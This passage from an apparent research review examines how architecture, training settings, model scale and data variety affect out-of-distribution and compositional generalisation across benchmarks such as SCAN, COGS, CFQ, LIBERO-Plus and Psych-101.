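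The SCAN result also depends on where the cutoff falls. The next table gives median accuracy on commands longer than the cutoff.

| Longest training answer | Standard | Shared layers | Relative positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 actions | 4% | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| 25 actions | 19% | 14% | 31% | 71% |
| 26 actions | 29% | 21% | 61% | 100% |
| 27 actions | 30% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
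| 40 actions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence about position encoding. Answers in SCAN never exceed 48 actions, so the test answers were at most eight actions longer than the longest training answer. Both versions with absolute positions still got every test command wrong in the typical run. Csordás and colleagues conclude that absolute encoding is the main reason Transformers stop too early on this task.

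The top rows are hard for a different reason. A cutoff of 22 leaves "walk around left thrice" out of training, and a cutoff of 24 includes it only on its own, as the "jump" split does with "jump". At 26, training also includes the phrase joined to a short command such as "walk left". The two versions with relative positions tied at 22 and 24 because neither could handle a phrase it had seen only on its own or not at all, and they tied again at 27 because both could do everything. Testing only at those cutoffs would have suggested that sharing layers made no difference.

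### Training settings that made as much difference as architecture

When a network adds word vectors to position vectors, their relative size matters. The usual method starts with small word vectors and multiplies them by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a vector. A second scales neither, and a third divides the position vectors by $\sqrt d$. On COGS, the standard Transformer scored 100 percent in distribution with all three methods, but 78, 62 and 80 percent out of distribution, respectively.

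That 18-point range is much larger than the 4-point range between the four architectures on the same task, and it could easily have produced a false result about architecture. Relative encoding scored 81 percent on COGS, which was 19 points above the unscaled absolute version but only one point above the best absolute version. No setting was best on every task. Dividing the position vectors worked best on COGS and PCFG, but on the place-value questions it reduced the standard version's accuracy from 12 percent to zero.

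The choice of when to stop training mattered even more. Researchers often use early stopping, which ends a run once the score on a validation set (held-out examples used for such decisions) has not improved for a set number of checks. The published COGS baseline applied this rule to an in-distribution validation set and scored 35 percent on the out-of-distribution test. Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65 percent. With further changes to the settings, they reached 81 percent.

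The rule failed because the validation score soon leveled off near 100 percent while accuracy on the new combinations was still rising. In some runs, early stopping would have selected a model with less than half the out-of-distribution accuracy that further training eventually reached. Longer training alone also helped on PCFG, where going from 25 passes over the data to about 237 raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent on longer instructions and from 72 to 87 percent on recombined ones.

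Even an out-of-distribution validation set can mislead a researcher who tracks the wrong measure on it. On COGS and CFQ, the out-of-distribution loss rose during training while accuracy improved. An invented example shows how this can happen. The loss on an item is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Early in training, a model gets half the items right with $p=0.7$ and has $p=0.2$ on the rest, so its average loss is 0.98. Later it gets 60 percent right with $p=0.99$, but $p$ has fallen to 0.01 on the other 40 percent. Accuracy has risen ten points, but the average loss has nearly doubled, to 1.85. Csordás and colleagues found this pattern in individual test items, where the loss fell on those the network answered correctly at some point in training and rose by more on the others.

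### A harder split on which all four tied

On the three CFQ splits with maximum compound divergence, all four versions averaged 20 percent. They also scored within a point of each other on each split, at 39 to 40 percent on the first, 9 to 10 on the second and 11 on the third. On CFQ's length split, with questions from the same source, the standard version scored 57 percent, the version with shared layers 77, the one with relative positions 64 and the one with both 81. Changing the kind of novelty therefore separated these architectures more than making the test harder did. Neither relative positions nor shared layers give a network an obvious way to translate combinations of rules absent from its training data, which may be why they had no effect on the maximum-divergence splits.

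The tie on the first of these splits also depended on the training settings. With a smaller batch (the number of examples the network processes before each update to its weights) and a different learning rate, accuracy on that split fell to 26 percent for the standard version and 36 percent for the one with both changes.

### Choosing models on out-of-distribution examples

Keysers and colleagues tuned their networks only on a random split of CFQ, to avoid leaking information about the test. Csordás and colleagues object that such a split provides no basis for choosing between models when every reasonable one scores about 100 percent on it. They want future datasets to include a validation set and a test set for both random and out-of-distribution splits.

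A researcher who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best out-of-distribution score will end up with settings that suit those particular examples. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose making the final test harder than the validation set. This is easy for length, because one can validate on examples somewhat longer than those in training and test on much longer ones. For other kinds of novelty, they suggest developing a method on some datasets and testing it on others that pose the same problem.

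Their own experiments lacked this safeguard. They studied early stopping and scaling on the test examples, and reported the best scaling where several were available. This probably makes some of the scores slightly too high, but it can't explain the advantage of relative encoding, because only the versions with absolute positions had several scalings.

### Much longer strings and the memory they require

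SCAN's longest answers are less than twice as long as the longest ones in a training set with a length cutoff of 26. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues set a tougher test of length in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), training networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. Their study covered 15 tasks and 20,910 models.

The Chomsky hierarchy, from the theory of computation, ranks tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them for inputs of any length. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states. For example, a machine has to remember only one bit to tell whether a string contains an even number of b's. Reversing a string is a context-free task and needs a stack, where the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. Writing a string out twice is context-sensitive and needs a tape that the machine can read at any point.

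Delétang and colleagues chose architectures to match. A recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. They gave some of these networks a stack and others a tape. They also tested the LSTM, a recurrent network that can learn to count, and Transformers with five different position encodings. For four of the tasks, the table shows the percentage of output symbols that were right, averaged over the longer lengths, for the best of ten seeds. Guessing would give 50 percent on the first three tasks and 20 percent on sorting.

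| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Write a string twice | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Sort symbols | 28 | 99 | 78 | 71 | 92 |

For the three kinds of RNN, the results in the first three rows closely follow the hierarchy. In several cases, a network that fitted the training lengths perfectly never did much better than chance on longer strings, however much data and training time it had. The internal behavior of the successful networks supports the memory explanation. When reversing a string, the network with a stack stored each symbol as it arrived and then removed them one by one, as a programmer would write the algorithm.

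Other results match the hierarchy less closely. No architecture learned binary multiplication or square roots. Sorting is a context-sensitive task, but LSTMs and Transformers managed it without a tape because sorting a few kinds of symbol only requires counting them. Transformers failed on the even-or-odd task, which is at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the position encodings, including the relative ones, are the cause. When a Transformer trained on up to 40 symbols received 50, its internal activity was similar to its activity on the training lengths, but when it received 150, the activity was completely different.

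That may also explain why relative encoding worked so well on SCAN and not here. A model may tolerate a few unfamiliar distances, but at ten times the training length most distances are unfamiliar. The comparison isn't exact, because these Transformers also had to produce their whole answer in one pass, without writing down intermediate steps. Taking the best of ten seeds makes the failures more convincing, since one lucky run would have counted as a success. But Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails under their training procedure might still solve the task with different weights.

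### Transformers and state space models on copying

A Transformer keeps every earlier symbol available, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, instead compress the text into a memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks do, so they need less memory and computation on long inputs. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) investigated what models lose by using a fixed-size memory.

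After training on random strings of up to 50 letters, Transformers, Mamba and an LSTM all copied strings of those lengths perfectly. On longer strings, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately for Mamba and the LSTM but declined gradually for the Transformers. The Transformers' results also depended on their position encoding. RoPE, a widely used encoding that rotates each vector by an angle depending on its position, did much worse than ALiBi, which weakens attention with distance, and worse than no encoding at all. (A model that writes from left to right can infer some order without an encoding, because each symbol can attend only to earlier ones.) A variant called Hard-ALiBi, in which some parts of the attention cover only the last few symbols and others cover all earlier ones, was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

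This contrasts sharply with the 53 percent that Transformers scored at writing a string twice. The difference in alphabet size may explain part of the gap. The Hard-ALiBi model appeared to copy by finding where the last five or so letters occurred earlier and writing the letter that came next, and its accuracy fell when Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences of five or more letters. Their 26-letter alphabet allows nearly 12 million five-letter sequences, so only about 4 percent of random 1,000-letter strings repeat one. Delétang and colleagues used two letters, which allow only 32 such sequences. Every string of more than 36 letters must then repeat one, so a method that copies almost perfectly with 26 letters would lose its place in the string.

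For state space models there is a hard limit. A memory of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ strings, and there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ over $D$ letters, so the share of random strings that the model copies correctly can't exceed

$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

However, this limit probably wasn't what stopped Mamba just beyond 50 letters. A memory of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could in principle hold about 6,800 letters. The failure seems to come from how the model learned to use its memory, which reflects inductive bias more than capacity. The models also tied at the training lengths partly because they were trained for long enough. In a separate experiment with strings of up to 300 letters, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model, so an in-distribution comparison early in training would have shown a large gap.

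A small change to the task reversed which models did better on strings longer than those in training. Jelassi and colleagues gave the models a string and a short key and asked for the letters that followed the key in the string. When the key came after the string, a model had to remember the whole string, and the Transformers did better on the longer strings. When the key came first, a model could scan for it while reading and ignore everything else, and Mamba and the LSTM handled the longer strings perfectly, outperforming two of the Transformer versions.

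The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Mamba had a slightly lower pretraining loss at each size than Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text. But when asked for a phone number from a list of 70 or more names, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). The largest models from each family were about equal at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba did worse on longer ones. Anyone choosing by pretraining loss would have picked the model that was worse at looking things up. Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrids that add some attention to a state space model.

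### Robots that succeed 98 percent of the time

Robotics has a recent example with much larger models. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle in a basket. The models tested on it receive camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to see. LIBERO is therefore about as close to a pure in-distribution test as robotics offers.

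*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 10,030 tasks that changes seven things one at a time, including the camera angle, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. The table shows success rates for five models, taken from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduced the last model listed.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
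|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 51.5% | 16.4% | 44.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 67.9% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 23.4% | 89.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

The usual LIBERO protocol has 40 tasks with 50 attempts each. With that many attempts, the 0.6-point gap between Fast-WAM and ΔWAM is about 1.3 standard errors. On LIBERO-Plus, the gap between them is 36 points. π0.5, which has the lowest LIBERO score, ranks second on LIBERO-Plus.

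π0.5 might even be first. ΔWAM's total is 4.4 points above the plain average of its scores on the seven changes, while the other four models' totals are within about two points of their averages. By plain average, π0.5 leads ΔWAM by 86.5 to 83.4. ΔWAM's narrow lead in the totals is therefore doubtful, but Fast-WAM clearly trails both models by more than 30 points.

A total score also hides differences in how models fail. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports a model that scored 98.1 percent on LIBERO, the same as X-VLA. When the camera was moved, the model succeeded 59.8 percent of the time and X-VLA 23.4 percent. When the arm started in a different pose, the model succeeded 48.2 percent of the time and X-VLA 89.7 percent. Which model is better depends on whether the camera position or the arm's starting pose is more likely to change.

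These models differ in training data as well as architecture, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Fei and colleagues came closer to isolating architecture by testing OpenVLA-OFT with and without a second camera on the robot's wrist. On LIBERO, the model succeeded 97.1 percent of the time with the wrist camera and 95.3 percent without it. When they moved the main camera, the figures were 59.7 and 16.8 percent. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so its close-up view changes little when the main camera moves. Testing on LIBERO alone would have shown a benefit of only about two points.

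*Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two models built on the same pretrained video model, which performed about equally on LIBERO but differed on LIBERO-Plus. *OpenWAM* (2026) reports more broadly that models that also learn to predict future video fit familiar conditions better but cope worse with unfamiliar ones than models without that training target. It also found that enough varied pretraining data can make up for the weakness of either kind of model. Consistent with this, OpenVLA-OFT improved when Fei and colleagues trained it further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its total score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. However, the new demonstrations came from the same automatic process as the test, so moved cameras were no longer really out of distribution for this model.

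A model can score well under changed conditions because it ignores the input that changed. Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to most models. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often went for the original object. The model had handled new wording by ignoring the instruction. Zhou and colleagues found the same with an instruction made of random letters.

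They also moved the objects further than LIBERO does. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and an earlier model, π0, never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time. A shift can also narrow the gap between models. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) disturbed the robots while they were working. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 64.6 to 36.4 percent and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1 to 64.6, so OpenVLA-OFT's lead shrank from 32.5 to 28.2 points.

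Some developers now use LIBERO mainly to show that a model still works under familiar conditions. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports a LIBERO score for this purpose and relies on LIBERO-Plus for a more informative comparison.

### Rankings that change with size

All of these comparisons fix the size of each model, but the better architecture at one size may not be better at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at up to five sizes on the same web text. They then fine-tuned the models on language tasks, including GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The fine-tuning results show whether models that predict text equally well also perform equally well on other tasks, though this is not strictly an out-of-distribution test, because the models trained on those tasks too.

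Three models with the same pretraining loss of 1.61 had very different scores on GLUE. A standard Transformer with 738 million parameters scored 86.4. A Funnel Transformer, which shortens the input as it passes through the layers, scored 79.8 with 2.9 billion parameters. An MLP-Mixer of about the same size, which mixes the input using fixed weights instead of attention, scored 57.3. Many GLUE tasks require comparing two pieces of text, and Tay and colleagues think architectures without attention are badly equipped for this.

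Their best-known example of a changed ranking involves the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search. The table gives SuperGLUE scores.

| Size | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer's early lead is weak evidence because it is less than a point, the model had about a fifth to a third more parameters at those two sizes, and it was already behind on GLUE at the small size. Its later deficit is larger and appears on other tasks too. The safer conclusion is that the two designs performed nearly equally when small but not when large, and that a researcher who could train only the two smallest sizes would not have foreseen the gap.

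Reusing weights across layers had helped small networks apply a few operations in new orders, but for learning from a large body of English text, having more weights seems to have mattered more. Tay and colleagues found Universal Transformers hard to enlarge, because sharing keeps the number of weights low, and repeating the shared layer more often used more computation without improving the results. ALBERT, which also shares its layers, got worse as it grew, falling from 73.7 on GLUE at 15 million parameters to 62.9 at 34 million. Tay and colleagues suspect that their version of ALBERT shared too much, since it used the same weights for reading the input and writing the output.

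## What larger models gain on each split

Researchers have found that a larger model, or one trained on more data, can improve on the in-distribution split and barely change on the out-of-distribution split, or the reverse. In some models, out-of-distribution scores rise or fall with size depending on how people adapt the model to the task. These results are easier to reconcile if we know what each study enlarged and how its test data differed from its training data.

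### Size that helped mainly on unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. This dataset records 10.7 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The in-distribution test uses new participants in the same experiments, and the out-of-distribution test uses 18 experiments that are not in Psych-101. The main comparison covers eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, because in the other two families the larger models were also newer and could read longer transcripts.

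Each error is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A blind guess between two options therefore has an error of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. On new participants, the eight models had average errors of 0.509 to 0.537, which correspond to typical probabilities of 60 to 58 percent for the actual choice. On new experiments, their average errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, which correspond to probabilities of 45 to 36 percent.

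The second range is almost nine times as wide as the first, but the two tests contain different tasks, and a nat may be easier to gain on one than the other. For example, tasks with more response options leave more room for models to differ. It is fairer to compare how much size helped on the same test before and after fine-tuning, so the table shows how many nats a tenfold larger model gained in each case.

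| Family and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, new participants | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3, new participants | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed about 80 percent of the benefit of model size on the familiar experiments and about 14 percent on the unfamiliar ones. For Llama-3, size had helped almost equally on both tests before fine-tuning, so a difference between the tasks can't easily explain why the benefit shrank so much more on the familiar experiments.

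The table also shows that larger models were already better at predicting the new experiments before they were fine-tuned on Psych-101, and that fine-tuning slightly reduced their lead. Extra size seems to have given them more general knowledge from pretraining that applies to new experiments, rather than a better ability to generalise from the 160 experiments in the training data.

On familiar experiments, size also had a cheap substitute. Oh and Gobet left the original weights alone and trained a small correction to each weight matrix, called an adapter. Apart from a scaling factor, the corrected matrix is

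$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. The rank $r$ limits how much fine-tuning can change. With $d=1{,}000$ and $r=16$, the adapter has 32,000 numbers, while the original matrix has a million.

The model size needed to match Centaur, an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 8 billion parameters at rank 4 to 0.6 billion at rank 32. A model with 0.6 billion parameters at rank 64 did about as well as one with 14 billion at rank 4. So a researcher who tried only rank 4 would have greatly overestimated the model size this test requires.

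More data helped less and less. For the 14-billion-parameter model, successive doublings of the training set gained 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Every subset contained all 160 experiments, so these gains came from adding participants to each experiment. Oh and Gobet did not test the effect of adding experiments, which they think would matter more.

The gains seem to be limited by the unpredictability of human choices, which is one source of the error that remains in a scaling law however large the model gets. But Oh and Gobet can't rule out that the training objective is the cause. Psych-101 may contain patterns that a model can't learn by being fine-tuned to predict the next choice, in which case a different method would lower the error further. They also used adapters throughout, so they don't know whether updating all the weights would help.

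In-distribution gains from fine-tuning were also a poor predictor of out-of-distribution gains. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning when tested on new participants, but only three beat it when tested on new experiments.

### Wider networks that gained only on familiar data

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* found nearly the opposite, using much smaller networks with no pretraining. The study covers eight prediction tasks, including flight delays, cooking times and the weather, with training sets of 10,000 to about ten million rows. The out-of-distribution test data comes from a later period than the training data in seven tasks, and from a different set of search queries in the eighth. The in-distribution test data is held out from the same historical data as the training set.

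The researchers trained 95,700 fully connected networks of 11 widths, with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters. Wider networks had a growing advantage on the in-distribution test for almost every dataset. Under distribution shift, more data still helped, but about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best results on most datasets.

At each width, the researchers tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and picked the best for each test, using validation data from the same source as that test. Poor training settings therefore can't explain the flat curve on later data.

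In practice, people often choose settings by an in-distribution score. A second experiment tested the effect of this by tuning networks and a method based on decision trees on either in-distribution or out-of-distribution validation data. With small training sets, the choice of validation data made little difference to results under shift. With about a million rows or more, networks chosen on in-distribution data could get worse on the later test data as the training set grew, even while their in-distribution scores kept improving. This was clearest when predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times, and the decision trees were less affected than the networks.

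An out-of-distribution curve that falls with more data may therefore reflect the rule for choosing models rather than a limit on what the networks can learn. Csordás and colleagues had found a similar problem with early stopping on COGS, and in the tabular tasks the problem got worse with scale.

A third experiment compared using validation data from the target period for validation with using it for training. It included TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that takes labelled rows as part of its input and makes predictions without changing its weights. The researchers restricted the training rows to make the shift stronger. For flight delays, they kept only flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on flights from 2024.

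Giving TabPFN between 5,000 and 40,000 labelled rows from the validation period helped a lot when there were few old rows. As the researchers added more old rows, its predictions for the test period got worse again. Dilution may be part of the reason, since 5,000 recent rows are a third of the input alongside 10,000 old ones but only 1 percent alongside 500,000. An ordinary network that used the recent rows only to choose its settings was generally more stable, and it gained little from more than 5,000 of them.

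### Physics inside and outside the training range

The tabular test sets differ from the training data because of real-world changes, but in a simulation researchers can choose exactly what changes. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple simulated scenes, such as a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. The error is the average difference between the balls' speeds in the generated video and their correct speeds.

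For a ball moving at constant speed within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for a model with 310 million parameters and three million training videos. Measuring the speeds from a perfect video produces an error of 0.010, so the model's share of the error fell from 0.012 to 0.002. Further scaling could hardly have improved the score.

When the balls' sizes or speeds lay outside the training range, the 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its in-distribution error. A 90-million-parameter model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million, with no clear trend. Kang and colleagues also tried a 456-million-parameter model on this task and saw no improvement. Their largest model was only about 20 times the size of their smallest, so much larger models might still do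 better, but the results in the measured range give no sign of it.

Further experiments suggest why size didn't help. The models often imitated the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model shown a slow ball might make it reverse direction partway through. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square might turn it into a ball, because it relied more on colour than on shape. A larger model can imitate its training videos more accurately, but it still has nothing suitable to imitate when a ball moves faster than any in those videos.

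Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 groups. Kang and colleagues tested the models on ten groups absent from training. As the training data grew from 600,000 to six million videos, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67 to 10 percent.

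This is a large improvement, though on a looser measure. People judged whether the videos looked plausible, and a ball's speed can be somewhat wrong without looking wrong.

### Pairs of scenes with opposite outcomes

A plausible video can even show the wrong event. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models, including current commercial ones, on 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one pair, a box sticks out over the edge of a table, just far enough to fall in one picture but not in the other. A model passes a pair only if it generates the correct outcome for both pictures. Random guessing would pass 25 percent of the pairs. A model that always makes the box fall would pass none, even though it would get half the pictures right.

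The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3 percent of the pairs. It passed 31.3 percent of the 150 pairs of realistic scenes, less than two standard errors above chance. No model passed more than 5.3 percent of the 150 simulated pairs. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often showed the same outcome for both pictures. However, the scoring was also strict, because a video counted as wrong if its outcome was unclear or the two automatic judges disagreed.

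Luo and colleagues report that larger models, newer versions and training on physics all helped little. This is limited evidence about size because the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. A benefit of size would also be hard to detect when the highest score is 8 pairs out of 150.

Luo and colleagues also used a more informative measure for the simulated tasks. They made rows of four pictures in which an object moved by equal steps, and only the middle step should change the outcome. The score was how often a model changed its prediction at the middle step minus how often it did so at the other steps. A model that ignores the relevant distance should score about zero whether it rarely changes its prediction or changes it at random. All the video models scored between −0.07 and 0.07, and none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

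The pictures contained enough information. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words, changed its prediction on 61 percent of the middle steps and 15 percent of the others. The video models could also usually draw the right event, since the best pass rate rose from 18.3 to 73.7 percent when the instructions stated the outcome. Their main weakness was working out which outcome the starting picture implied, and a test of realistic motion would not reveal this.

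### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

The method of applying a pretrained model to a task can determine whether larger models do any better out of distribution. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compares three such methods on translating sentences into formal queries or commands. The data included COGS, CFQ and two sets of requests written by people.

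Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. Prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and trains a short series of vectors placed before every input. In-context learning trains nothing, and the model receives some solved examples along with the new sentence. Qiu and colleagues used five versions of T5, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and three of PaLM, with 8 billion to 540 billion.

With full fine-tuning, accuracy on new combinations generally stayed flat or fell as the models grew, except on CFQ. It rose most with in-context learning, but even the 540-billion-parameter model usually did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models. Prompt tuning scaled better than full fine-tuning and sometimes scored higher at the same size.

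Qiu and colleagues used prompt tuning only with T5 and in-context learning only with PaLM, so differences between these methods may partly reflect differences between the models. They also ran each test once, so small differences may be noise. Both model families are now old, and the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems.

One set of requests concerned calendars and the structure of an organisation, but very few training examples combined the two. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the members of the team, while the largest created an event titled "Team Meeting". The largest model treated the whole request as a calendar task, as most training requests were. With full fine-tuning, larger models made this kind of error more often.

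On a set of geography questions, the 11-billion-parameter T5 mistook a river that flows through a place for a river located in it. In the training answers, the word for "river" came before the symbol for "located in" 51 times and before the symbol for "flows through" four times. For 72 percent of this model's errors on the split, the wrong sequence of three symbols was more common in training than the right one. Larger models relied less on such frequencies with prompt tuning or in-context learning, but not consistently with fine-tuning.

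In-distribution curves for fine-tuning were flat too, but at much higher accuracy. On COGS and CFQ, even the smallest models scored 100 percent. For the datasets written by people, Qiu and colleagues inspected up to 20 examples per dataset that every model had got wrong. They attributed 30 percent of the errors on the geography questions and 70 percent on the calendar requests to faulty annotations or symbols missing from training. On the splits with new combinations, such problems explained only about 15 percent of the geography errors and 10 percent of the calendar errors.

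Saturation isn't the whole explanation, however. When Qiu and colleagues cut the CFQ training set from about 90,000 examples to 1,000, in-distribution scores dropped well below the ceiling, but larger fine-tuned T5 models still did worse than smaller ones. They don't have a full explanation for this.

For in-context learning, the choice of solved examples mattered as much as any other factor. On calendar requests that also involved the organisation's structure, the largest PaLM scored 9.5 percent when a standard search for similar sentences supplied the examples, and 43.5 percent when the search could use the correct answer to find examples with matching parts. Real users don't have the correct answer in advance, but the gap shows how much the model's score depended on the examples.

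A search for similar sentences can miss examples that a new combination requires. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the closest match may be "Schedule a meeting with Alex", which doesn't show how to find a manager. "Who is my manager" does show this, although it looks less similar.

### More examples or more combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the most direct case for scale. They trained ordinary fully connected networks from scratch on tasks of the form

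$$f(x)=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} z_k\Theta_k x\Big).$$

Each task uses $K$ matrices $\Theta_k$ from a set of $M$ modules, adds them with weights $z_k$ between 0.5 and 1, and applies the sum to the input $x$. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$, which is the same in every task, produces the output. The network receives $x$ and a description of the task. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 from 32.

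Networks did better on unseen tasks when they were trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks they needed to do well grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. In one series, Redhardt and colleagues withheld up to 99.9 percent of the tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did consistently better on the unseen ones, which is a little surprising because they have more room to memorise the training tasks separately.

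A proof in the same paper helps explain this. For a given accuracy, the number of neurons a network needs to combine modules correctly grows in proportion to the number of modules, $M$, while the capacity needed to memorise every task grows roughly as $M^K$. As $M$ increases, the general solution therefore becomes far smaller than the memorised one. The experiments suggest that gradient descent often found the general solution, though the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

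The result holds only if every module appears in training and the modules don't form separate groups. For example, if modules 1 to 8 occur only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, the training tasks don't show how to combine module 3 with module 12. The test tasks also drew their inputs $x$ from the same range as training, so these experiments test generalization to new combinations of modules but not to larger values of $x$.

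Adding training tasks adds both data and variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separates the two for image recognition. Each picture has two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, with $n$ possible values each. Training includes $k$ combinations for every value, so it covers $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations. With $n=4$ and $k=2$, the network sees 8 combinations and must recognise the other 8.

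Eight positions and twelve rotations turn those 8 combinations into 768 pictures. Uselis and colleagues found that adding more pictures of the same combinations did not improve recognition of unseen combinations, but increasing the number of values and combinations did. To favour the networks, they used the test itself to choose when to stop training, so poor model selection can't explain the failures.

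Networks trained on the most varied data also came to represent the attributes in a simple way, as vectors that add up. If a red circle is represented by the vector for red plus the vector for circle, and so on, then

$$u_{\text{blue square}}=u_{\text{blue circle}}+u_{\text{red square}}-u_{\text{red circle}}.$$

Three familiar pictures are enough to work out the representation of a fourth that the network has never seen. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this structure, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. The calculation works only if the familiar combinations link all the values, a condition similar to the one Redhardt and colleagues required for their modules.

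Collecting more web data doesn't necessarily provide such variety. In LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images, many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple", occur rarely or never. Pretrained image models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect.

The distinction also matters for Kang and colleagues' experiment with combinations of objects. They used 100,000 videos per group of objects and increased the number of groups from 6 to 60, so the amount of data and the number of combinations both rose tenfold. Either could explain the drop in implausible videos. Training on six groups with a million videos each would show how much quantity alone contributes. Uselis and colleagues' results suggest that it would contribute little, although recognising a shape and predicting a collision are very different tasks.

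### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement is probably due to differences in what each test changes from the training data. Kang and colleagues used the same general kind of video model for two tests and found that scale gave no benefit for speeds outside the training range but a large one for new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues and Uselis and colleagues tested only new combinations, so their positive results are compatible with failure outside the training range. Camposampiero and colleagues also found such failure when a test required new attribute values.

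The effect of size also depends on where a model's knowledge comes from. The tabular networks started from random weights, so extra width could only help them fit the historical data more closely, including patterns that later disappeared. Oh and Gobet's larger models had more knowledge from pretraining, some of which applied to the new experiments whether or not Psych-101 contained anything relevant. Size therefore means different things in the two studies, even though both plot it as a number of parameters.

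Fine-tuning may preserve or damage what a model gained in pretraining. This would explain why Qiu and colleagues got better scaling curves from methods that left the model's weights unchanged, and why larger models kept their advantage in Oh and Gobet's study, which trained only small adapters. But Oh and Gobet tested models on new experiments only with rank-16 adapters. If the explanation is right, the larger models' advantage should shrink when that test is repeated at higher ranks and with all the weights trainable.

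## When the held-out score does predict the other one

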